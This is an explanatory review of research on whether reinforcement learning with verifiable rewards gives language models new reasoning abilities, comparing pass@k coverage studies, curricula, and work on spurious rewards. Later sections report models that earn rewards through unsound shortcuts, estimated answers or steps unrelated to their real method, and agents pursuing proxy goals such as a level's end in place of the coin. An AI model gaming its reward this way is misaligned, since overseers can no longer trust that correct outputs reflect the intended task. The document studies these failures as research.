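The best-known evidence for reweighting comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, and used pass@k at large k to estimate coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once.

The mathematics tests compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH collections. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small, hard ones. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

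The trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. The results for code were similar. Yue and colleagues list results for a block of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, of which the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and one other.

They also ran their own training on 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested on 821 others. These are the results for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B:

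| Steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps were a good trade-off, raising pass@1 on the test problems by 15 points and lowering coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised test pass@1 by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. Pass@1 on the training problems kept rising, so someone tracking only that measure would have seen no reason to stop.

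Training didn't always reduce coverage. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and all six produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model's 96.2%. Three of the six also slightly outperformed the base model on the 821 test problems. But none of the six came close to reliably solving the problems the base model could solve within 256 attempts, since their pass@1 was 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256.

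Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. This is surprising because the theoretical optimum under such a penalty keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as in the base model.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. For two AIME problems, they measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a low value means that the base model gives the text's tokens high probability on average. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, as did the responses the base model was most likely to generate.

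This evidence is weaker than it seems, both because it covers only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide one unlikely but decisive step. If the base model gives a single token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the solution's perplexity by less than 1%, even though the base model would almost never generate it.

For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. Distillation shows the model solutions it would not have found itself, so learning doesn't depend on the model first reaching a correct solution by chance.

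### Counting gains and losses separately

Average coverage can stay flat while a model gains some questions and loses others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared models question by question. They drew up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other benchmarks, including code. The table counts the questions that each pair of models solved at least once:

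| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. ProRL-1.5B-v1's pass@8192 on Minerva fell from 71.7% to 63.6%, with 22 questions lost and none gained. Its pass@2048 on LiveCodeBench v5 fell from 46.4% to 43.0%, with 21 problems lost and 10 gained. The 7B models hardly changed on LiveCodeBench v5. AceReason, for example, lost six problems and gained five.

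Some of this turnover is chance. If a question has a pass rate of 1 in 8,192 under both models, each model finds a solution 63% of the time, so exactly one of them succeeds in 47% of comparisons. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain 23 against 16 for the Phi model, but hardly 163 against 36.

ProRL's starting model also had more questions to lose than to gain, since it had solved 2,563 and missed 841. The first ProRL model lost about 6% of the solved questions and gained about 4% of the missed ones, so the rates are less lopsided than the raw counts.

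These losses must come from the training process, through effects such as limited sampling and interference between problems that share parameters, because the reward does not require them. Wu and colleagues show that if training multiplied the probability of every correct rollout by the same factor, as the ideal optimum under a KL penalty does, no problem's pass rate would fall and pass@k could only rise.

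A different training method can also avoid the losses with the same model and dataset. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO had the higher pass@1, 40.8% against 36.0%, but at 256 attempts it reached 55.2%, against 66.9% for supervised fine-tuning and 63.2% for the base model. Fine-tuning matched or beat the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO fell below it on four. The fine-tuned model had more information to learn from, however, because it was also trained on worked solutions.

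### The case for prolonged training

*ProRL* (2025) introduced the method behind the first two models in the table and also makes a leading claim on the other side. In it, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if it runs long enough on varied enough tasks. They trained for more than 2,000 steps and reported successes on tasks where the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. They saw the least expansion in areas such as mathematics, where the starting model was already strong. Four of the researchers later worked on *The Invisible Leash* as well.

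ProRL relied on much more than the reward. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training problems were varied and included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated tasks with automatic checks. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference model, but the developers periodically replaced the reference with the current model so that training could keep changing it. They also filtered out groups of answers that all earned the same reward, and loosened the limit on how much an update could raise the probability of a rare token.

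Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, concentrating on tasks that its developers had singled out as hard for the starting model:

| Task | pass@1: start, ProRL | Largest k | pass@k: start, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 8,192 | 100%, 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12%, 96% | 2,048 | 100%, 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0%, 88% | 4,096 | 90%, 100% |
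| Boxnet | 2%, 10% | 16,384 | 35%, 49% |
| Family relationships | 14%, 84% | 1,024 | 100%, 88% |
| Leg counting | 4%, 28% | 1,024 | 40%, 30% |

There is evidence for both new abilities and reweighting. On Boxnet, the trained model was still well ahead of the starting model after 16,384 attempts, so it seems to have learned something that the starting model rarely produces. On family relationships, it was far more reliable but could no longer answer some questions at all.

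Answer format affects these comparisons. The starting model often wrote a fraction or a list in a form the verifier rejected, while ProRL had been trained on the expected form. With a strict verifier, learning the format looks the same as learning to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made answer extraction more tolerant before they counted. Some of the remaining expansion may come from the model learning to combine parts it could already produce, since a long answer fails if any part of it fails.

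For graph colouring with 20 vertices, whether the starting model already had the ability depends on what counts as an ability. It solved 90% of the puzzles when given 4,096 attempts at each, which would imply a pass rate of about 1 in 1,800 if all the puzzles were equally hard. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain a success, so the model probably learned much of this skill from easier puzzles during ProRL training. Most people would describe a rise from 1 in 1,800 to 88% as learning to colour graphs, though it counts as reweighting if any positive probability of success counts as an ability.

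### Staged problems and worked examples

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to provide a signal where plain reinforcement learning has none. They sorted training problems by how many attempts the model being trained needed for its first success, up to a limit of 256. A teacher model then wrote structured solutions to ten problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved within 256. The model learned from these solutions by supervised fine-tuning, then practised with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. The researchers ran this cycle three times, re-sorting the problems each time.

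They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, the base versions left 538 questions unsolved within 256 attempts, and the curriculum versions solved 226 of them. The curriculum versions left 350 unsolved in total, which implies that they failed on 38 that the base versions had solved. They therefore gained more questions than they lost, whereas Wu and colleagues found the opposite.

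The counts don't fully agree with the reported percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved questions before training, but the count is 86. Over all five models, the percentages still imply a fall in unsolved questions, from about 544 to 371.

A bigger concern is that some starting scores are very low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 in one attempt. Wu and colleagues measured 94% on that benchmark for an older 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A tight limit on response length or an unrecognised answer format could explain such a low score. If so, part of the improvement might come from learning to finish or present an answer.

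Plain reinforcement learning also did unusually badly in some tests. It brought Qwen2.5-7B to 24.0% on MATH-500, whereas GRPO brought the same base model to 74.4% in Yue and colleagues' experiment. Its effect varied widely between models, despite an average loss of 0.5 points. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by about 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by about 15. On Qwen3-8B, it matched or beat the curriculum on every measure except pass@256 on AIME 2024.

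The main comparison has only three versions of each model (base, plain and curriculum), so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the staging. The results are evidence that a little outside help near the limit of a model's ability can widen its coverage, but not that the reward did this alone.

Hints during training are another way to get a first success. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* starts by putting two solved examples before half of the training problems, then steadily reduces that share to zero. The model gets no examples at test time. On a word-sorting task, examples alone raised the base model's success rate from 1.3% to 8.7%. If all the problems were equally hard, this would cut the chance that sixteen rollouts all fail from 81% to 23%.

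After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct sorted words correctly 75.7% of the time with this method and 53.3% with plain GRPO. The method beat GRPO on all five puzzle tasks with both models tested, although some gains were only one or two points. When combined with RLOO instead of GRPO, it helped on three tasks and hurt on two.

The experiments also included Q, a programming language that is rare in pretraining data. Plain GRPO taught a 7B model to write valid Q 89% of the time, but its programs passed all the tests on only 5.0% of problems. With examples as hints during training, 81% of programs were valid and 26.3% passed all the tests. The model had already had extra pretraining on Q, and the reward gave partial credit for each test passed, so it could learn from programs that were only partly right. These experiments measured success in single attempts, so they show that hints make training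 more effective, but not whether repeated sampling from the base model would have found the same solutions.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

Large values of k make lucky guesses likely. On an AIME question, 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose answers are more scattered has more chances to be right by accident. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's answers on AIME 2024 were much less scattered than its starting model's, so the starting model probably benefits more from lucky guesses.

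Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a pass rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The base model had sound reasoning for five of six hard questions, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

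These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but the AIME sample is very small. A stricter version of pass@k counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. Code tasks are a simpler safeguard against guessing, since a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck, and coverage fell on those tasks too.

Sampling settings can also make a model appear to lose an ability. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on taking the less likely of two branches. If the model gives that branch a probability of 20%, these settings reduce it to about 9%. If training lowers the 20% to 10%, the settings remove the branch entirely, provided the software applies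 temperature before top-p, as is usual. The ability then appears lost in the pass@k results, although the model would still take the branch 10% of the time at a temperature of 1.

Raising the sampling temperature restores some of these branches. Yue and colleagues raised it for a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Randomness from token to token also poorly predicts how varied the answers are. The ProRL model's tokens were less predictable than its starting model's, but its final answers were less varied.

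No finite number of failures can show that an ability is absent. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the pass rate is

1 - 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. For 8,192 attempts, Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. For the 256 attempts that Cai and colleagues used, the limit is 1.2%. A problem with that pass rate would produce a success in about one group of sixteen out of six, so some of the problems they class as beyond the model may be within reach of ordinary training.

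Any finite language model that samples without cutting off unlikely tokens gives every possible answer some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a correct one. A useful definition of ability therefore needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the purpose. A model with a pass rate of 0.002 has a pass@1000 of 86%, but it fails 99.8% of the time on a single attempt. If training raised its pass rate to 0.8, pass@1000 would rise by only 14 points.

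Pass@k at large k helps test whether the pretrained model can already produce a solution that further training could make more likely. Pass@1 is more relevant to someone who will rely on a single answer. Researchers can therefore correctly report that a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, and that it is much better at solving problems in one attempt.

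### Learning from failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu and colleagues trained models by lowering the probability of failed rollouts and ignoring the successful ones. This raised pass@k above the base model's at every k up to 256 and often matched or beat ordinary training. When they reinforced only the successes, pass@1 rose but pass@k fell at larger k.

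The difference seems odd at first, because the two methods have the same expected gradient. Failures contribute -∇p to the average of ∇log π, so weighting each failure by -1 gives an expected gradient of ∇p, as does weighting each success by +1.

Chance affects the methods differently. Suppose two correct routes through a maze are equally likely and the policy has a separate logit for each route. Reinforcing a sampled success raises that route's logit and lowers the other's, so one route can come to dominate by chance. Penalising a failure raises both logits by the same amount, so the two routes remain equally likely. Once every rollout on a problem succeeds, training on failures alone stops, but reinforcing successes without a baseline continues to favour whichever route is sampled.

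All-failed groups have an effect too, because a weight of -1 on each failure makes the answers the model just tried less likely and all others more likely. But when a problem is very hard, most of those other answers are also wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and one wrong answer accounts for 5% of its attempts, eliminating that answer raises the pass rate only to about 1 in 950. Training on failures can make a model's habitual mistakes less likely and protect rare solutions, but it provides little information about what a correct solution looks like.

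### Controlling what the base model has seen

Most of these experiments start from models whose pretraining data outsiders can't inspect. If such a model begins to solve a kind of problem after reinforcement learning, it may have learned the method during that training, or the method may have been in its pretraining data and the model rarely used it. Sampling can't distinguish a method the model never saw from one it is very unlikely to use.

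The distinction is easier to test with invented tasks, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, 2025) also controlled the pretraining, using synthetic reasoning problems built from known operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On problems the model had already mastered, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. Cai and colleagues cite this finding to support practising on problems that are hard but still solvable.

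These experiments give the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills. But their tasks are much simpler than competition mathematics or software engineering, where the basic operations are harder to identify.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that this training makes models much more reliable on problems they already solve occasionally, and that it needs some successes to start from. Wu and colleagues doubt that it could unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. ProRL, the curriculum and the hints all start from capable models and add some kind of help.

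Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might do better. Their training runs lasted 450 steps on 2,000 problems, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. MaxRL's results are also evidence against the idea that training must narrow coverage, since its models beat their base models at large k in seven of eight comparisons.

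Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "new" means. Reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything new if the word means a solution to which the base model gave zero probability, because it can only reinforce what the model samples. But there are good examples of models learning to usually solve a problem that they used to fail nearly every time, which is new in a weaker sense. It is still unclear how far a model can get by using each newly reliable skill to reach slightly harder problems, and how often it needs outside help to reach them.

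## Correct outcomes from unsound reasoning or unintended goals

A model can build on a newly learned skill only if the skill is sound, but an outcome check does not test soundness. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, so the verifier assigns a reward of 1. Training then makes the whole rollout more likely, including the invalid cancellation.

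Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit for a result. GRPO does not address it within a rollout, since it gives every token the same advantage.

Over many rollouts, some of the credit sorts itself out. Take any feature of a rollout, such as a particular step, phrase or mistake. Let p be the pass rate on the problem and q the pass rate among rollouts that have the feature. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of those rollouts is

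(q - p) / √(p(1 - p))

Training therefore tends to reinforce whatever accompanies success more often than average. An irrelevant remark that appears equally often in passing and failing rollouts gets no net push on average, although chance will push it up or down in any one group. A mistake that usually leads to a wrong answer is discouraged on average. For example, simplifying a fraction by striking out shared digits works for 16/64 but fails for 13/36, so training on a varied set of fractions will discourage it.

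### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this observation into a theorem. They call a chain of reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let c be the share of rollouts with a correct chain, α the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect chain. The pass rate is then cα + (1 - c)β, and the average advantages are

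correct chains: (1 - c)(α - β) / σ

incorrect chains: -c(α - β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of the chains are correct, with α at 0.9 and β at 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and -0.36.

The theorem assumes, first, that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable and contains both passes and failures. The second and more important assumption is that a correct chain is more likely than an incorrect one to lead to the right answer (α > β), which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They argue that pretraining on a huge amount of text makes this true. They accept that the assumption can fail, because a base model may have a bias that gives the right answer by coincidence, and training would then reinforce the bias.

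Some evidence fits the general mechanism. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by RLVR and found that the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates, which are not necessarily sound, had become more common.

### Shortcuts that work as well as the real method

If a shortcut passes as often as the real method, α equals β and both average advantages are zero. The reward then does not favour sound reasoning, and the approach the trained model ends up using depends on which one the base model uses more and on chance in sampling. The spurious programs in Guu and colleagues' experiments were shortcuts of this kind, because they passed the check just as the correct programs did.

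The assumption can also hold at the start of training and fail later, because β is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning. In this example, an original calculation like the one after it, one of the unsound approaches is a shortcut that works slightly more often than the real method, perhaps because it leaves less room for arithmetic slips:

| Reasoning | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Average advantage |
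|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +1.28 |
| Reliable shortcut | 10% | 95% | +1.38 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 70% | 5% | -0.56 |

Unsound chains as a whole pass only 16% of the time, so the theorem applies and sound chains gain at first, but the shortcut gains more. As training removes the other errors, the shortcut makes up a growing share of the remaining unsound chains, and β rises towards 0.95. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but here it ends up above α, so training starts to favour the shortcut over the real method.

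A positive average advantage also doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning becomes more likely. Suppose the model can write 300 sound solutions, each with a probability of 0.1%, and one unsound solution that also passes, with a probability of 20%. The remaining 50% is divided equally among 500 wrong attempts. The sound solutions have an average advantage of +1, while the unsound solution and the wrong attempts together average -0.43. Yet if every text has its own logit, exact gradient ascent reduces the total share of sound solutions from 30% to about 0.6% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. This happens because the unsound solution starts out 200 times as likely as any one sound solution, so its logit initially rises 200 times as fast.

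A real language model is less extreme because its rollouts share parameters. The conclusion that training increases the share of correct chains depends on both this sharing and the inequality between α and β.

Question format also affects β. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model with flawed reasoning can still pick the right option, and that its chance of doing so by pure guessing depends on the number of options. That chance is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Open-ended questions make guessing harder still, but they lack the plausible wrong options that can expose a flawed argument.

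### Counting only successes with a sound chain

To test their theory, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts has both the right answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT). If 40 of 1,024 attempts at a problem reach the right answer but only two of those use correct reasoning, pass@16 is about 47% and CoT-pass@16 is about 3%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the base model's training data ended.

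The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model needed only a few attempts to find correct solutions, so the results showed little difference. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

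There were too many chains to read by hand, so another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each one several times. Wen and colleagues reported results for three rules, which accepted a chain if at least one verdict, a majority or all of them were favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors but not consistent bias. The judge was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model that was itself trained by reinforcement learning, so it may favour the detailed style of such models and reject a terse but valid solution as incomplete.

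These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yue and colleagues, who read chains by hand and found that the base model had at least one sound chain for most of the hard problems they checked. At large k, both tests require only one sound chain per problem. Some of the disagreement may come from the different models and small sets of questions in the two studies, and some from differences in how strictly the chains were judged.

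Wen and colleagues also tracked their own training run on about 17,000 problems. As their theory predicts, the share of right answers with a correct chain of thought rose from the earliest steps, and CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still had flawed reasoning.

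The advantage formula helps explain why flaws remain. Once every rollout on a problem passes, all the advantages are zero, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Training can therefore improve reasoning only while bad reasoning still causes some wrong answers.

### Two puzzles with solutions that a program can check

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (October 2025), Alam and Rastogi needed no judge because they used puzzles with exactly one optimal solution. In activity scheduling, the model gets a list of activities with start and end times and must choose the largest set that do not overlap. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it must find the longest series of numbers from a list, kept in the order given, in which each number is larger than the one before it. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is the last three numbers, and the answer is the length of that series, 3.

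The model had to report both the solution and its length, so a program could check each separately. Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, at first rewarding only the length. They then drew 256 responses per test puzzle and scored the most common one. These are the results for scheduling, including a later run that rewarded only the exact solution:

| Most common response is right about | Base model | Reward for the length | Reward for the exact solution |
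|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activities | 24% | 68% | 74% |
| Which activities | 0.4% | 34% | 72% |

On this task, rewarding the length also taught the model a good deal about finding the schedule, as Wen and colleagues would predict, but the most common length was right twice as often as the most common schedule.

On the subsequence task, however, the same reward led the model to stop writing out its reasoning within a few updates and give only a short final answer. The model became better at stating the subsequence's length but was worse than the base model at finding the subsequence itself. The lists had at most 16 numbers, so the length could take only a few values, and the model could learn to estimate it without finding the subsequence. A small bonus for including reasoning kept the responses long but didn't fix the problem.

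Alam and Rastogi looked for the shortcuts directly by predicting the model's stated lengths from simple features of each list, such as how often the numbers rise. These features explained none of the variation in the base model's answers, but 74% after the model was trained on the length alone. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the model's poor recovery of the subsequence itself, because some of the features come from patience sorting, a method that can find the exact length. They could therefore also predict the answers of a model that solved every puzzle properly.

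### Feedback on the steps

An obvious remedy is to reward the reasoning steps as well as the result, which researchers call process feedback, as opposed to outcome feedback. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on school mathematics problems. Outcome feedback led to about as many correct final answers as process feedback and required less labelling. However, they needed either process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it to get correct reasoning steps.

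Alam and Rastogi's exact-solution reward falls between the two because it checks more of the output but not how the model produced it. On the subsequence task, it raised the share of puzzles where the model's most common subsequence was correct from about 8% to 42%, and the share where its most common length was correct from 58% to 63%. Partial credit for a correct beginning did about as well on subsequences and better on lengths, reaching 70%.

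Another experiment rewarded a model only for correctly sorting the activities by end time, the first step in the standard method for solving the scheduling puzzle. Accuracy on the puzzle fell to almost zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. The model recovered if training switched to the ordinary answer reward after 10 updates. If the switch came after 30 updates, the model could no longer improve, even on the training puzzles.

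Combining the sorting reward with rewards for the length and the solution prevented the collapse, but it didn't improve sorting on the test puzzles. The models trained on exact solutions often began their responses with a list that was supposed to be sorted, but only about 2% of these lists were fully correct. Those models still usually found the right schedule, so they can't have been relying on the list in the way they appeared to. A reward for a step can therefore fail because the model learns the step instead of the task, or because the visible step has little to do with how the model reaches the answer.

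### Agents that learned the place instead of the object

The same ambiguity affects an agent's goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to play simple video games from screen pixels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

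Langosco and colleagues got the same result in a maze. They trained a simulated mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still navigated well, but it went to that corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts capably in a new situation but as if it were maximising a different reward. "Goal" here describes behaviour, as "implicit preference" does.

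No reward for reaching the cheese could have prevented this in the training mazes. Suppose one designer gives a 1 for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the top right corner. If the cheese is always in that corner, every rollout gets the same reward from both designers, so the advantages, the updates and the trained network are identical too. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, that network can't do what both designers intended. This differs from the case of a badly written reward, because the reward for reaching the cheese was correct and the agent scored poorly by it once the cheese moved.

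What the agent learns in such a case depends on which features the network picks up more easily. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it had learned colour more than shape, although the training reward did not favour colour.

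The network can learn two different substitutes for the intended goal at once. The training algorithm used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

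More varied training helps if it separates the intended goal from the substitute. Langosco and colleagues' training levels differed in layout and difficulty, but that didn't help because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the results. In those levels, running to the end no longer guarantees the reward, so agents that go for the coin get more reward than agents that ignore it.

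If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident about half the time, moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its success rate by only about one percentage point. This small difference in reward is still enough to matter over a long training run, because the other 98% of levels give no advantage to ignoring the coin.

How much variety an agent needs depends on the task. In the maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in successive runs. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a replication of CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

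Later studies paid more attention to accidental successes. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding hazards, so the 59% may not indicate partial success. *CoinRun* also tested a method called ACE, which let the agent keep learning in the levels with moved coins without reward information. That agent went back for the coin in situations where the standard agent got stuck. However, ACE needs access to the new situations, which designers may not have in advance.

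*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did the same for the colour experiment. In its mazes, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time, so the paper treats choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. By that standard, the original figure of 89% looks like a full preference for colour, though the mazes were built slightly differently.

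For a language model, the equivalent of the corner is any feature that coincides with the right answer in all the training problems. Adding more problems won't help if the feature coincides with the right answer in those too.

### Improvement from random and wrong rewards

If sound reasoning, shortcuts and habits can all benefit from a reward for correct answers, then a rise in accuracy doesn't show which of them training reinforced. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that the marks need not even depend on correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several kinds of reward, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%:

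| What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random draw | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gains from wrong answers are partly understandable, since many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly good reasoning. The gains from random marks are harder to explain. They can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct, because most of the penalised ones are correct too. In the formula for average advantages, a random mark gives every feature the same pass rate, so the average push on each feature is zero.

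The effect varied greatly between models. Random and wrong rewards mostly did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed accuracy by -0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote such code in 65% of its responses, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35%, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy.) Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share rose and then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

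They then tested whether the code was responsible. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, while the same opening lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points. Rewarding boxed answers only when the response contained no Python removed the gain from that reward. But the same restriction left the gain from rewarding wrong answers intact on MATH-500, so code can't explain all of the improvement. If the model's accuracy with code and its accuracy without code had both stayed the same, a complete switch to code would have added only 11.5 points, so the model must also have improved in other ways, such as by repeating itself less.

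### Competing explanations

The current version of the paper, from February 2026, attributes the learning signal to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. To limit how far these updates move the model, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, and stops suppressing it once its probability has fallen by that fraction. If the fraction is 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, but GRPO stops pushing it down at 72%. A token that starts at 10% can reach both limits, at 12% and 8%. Random marks push up and down equally often, so clipping can leave a net push towards tokens that were already likely. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthens habits from pretraining, which helps if those habits are good.

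Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. However, results also differed widely between runs, and some runs improved by chance, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from a few runs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive limits on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but this alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and relate these gains to the model's strength.

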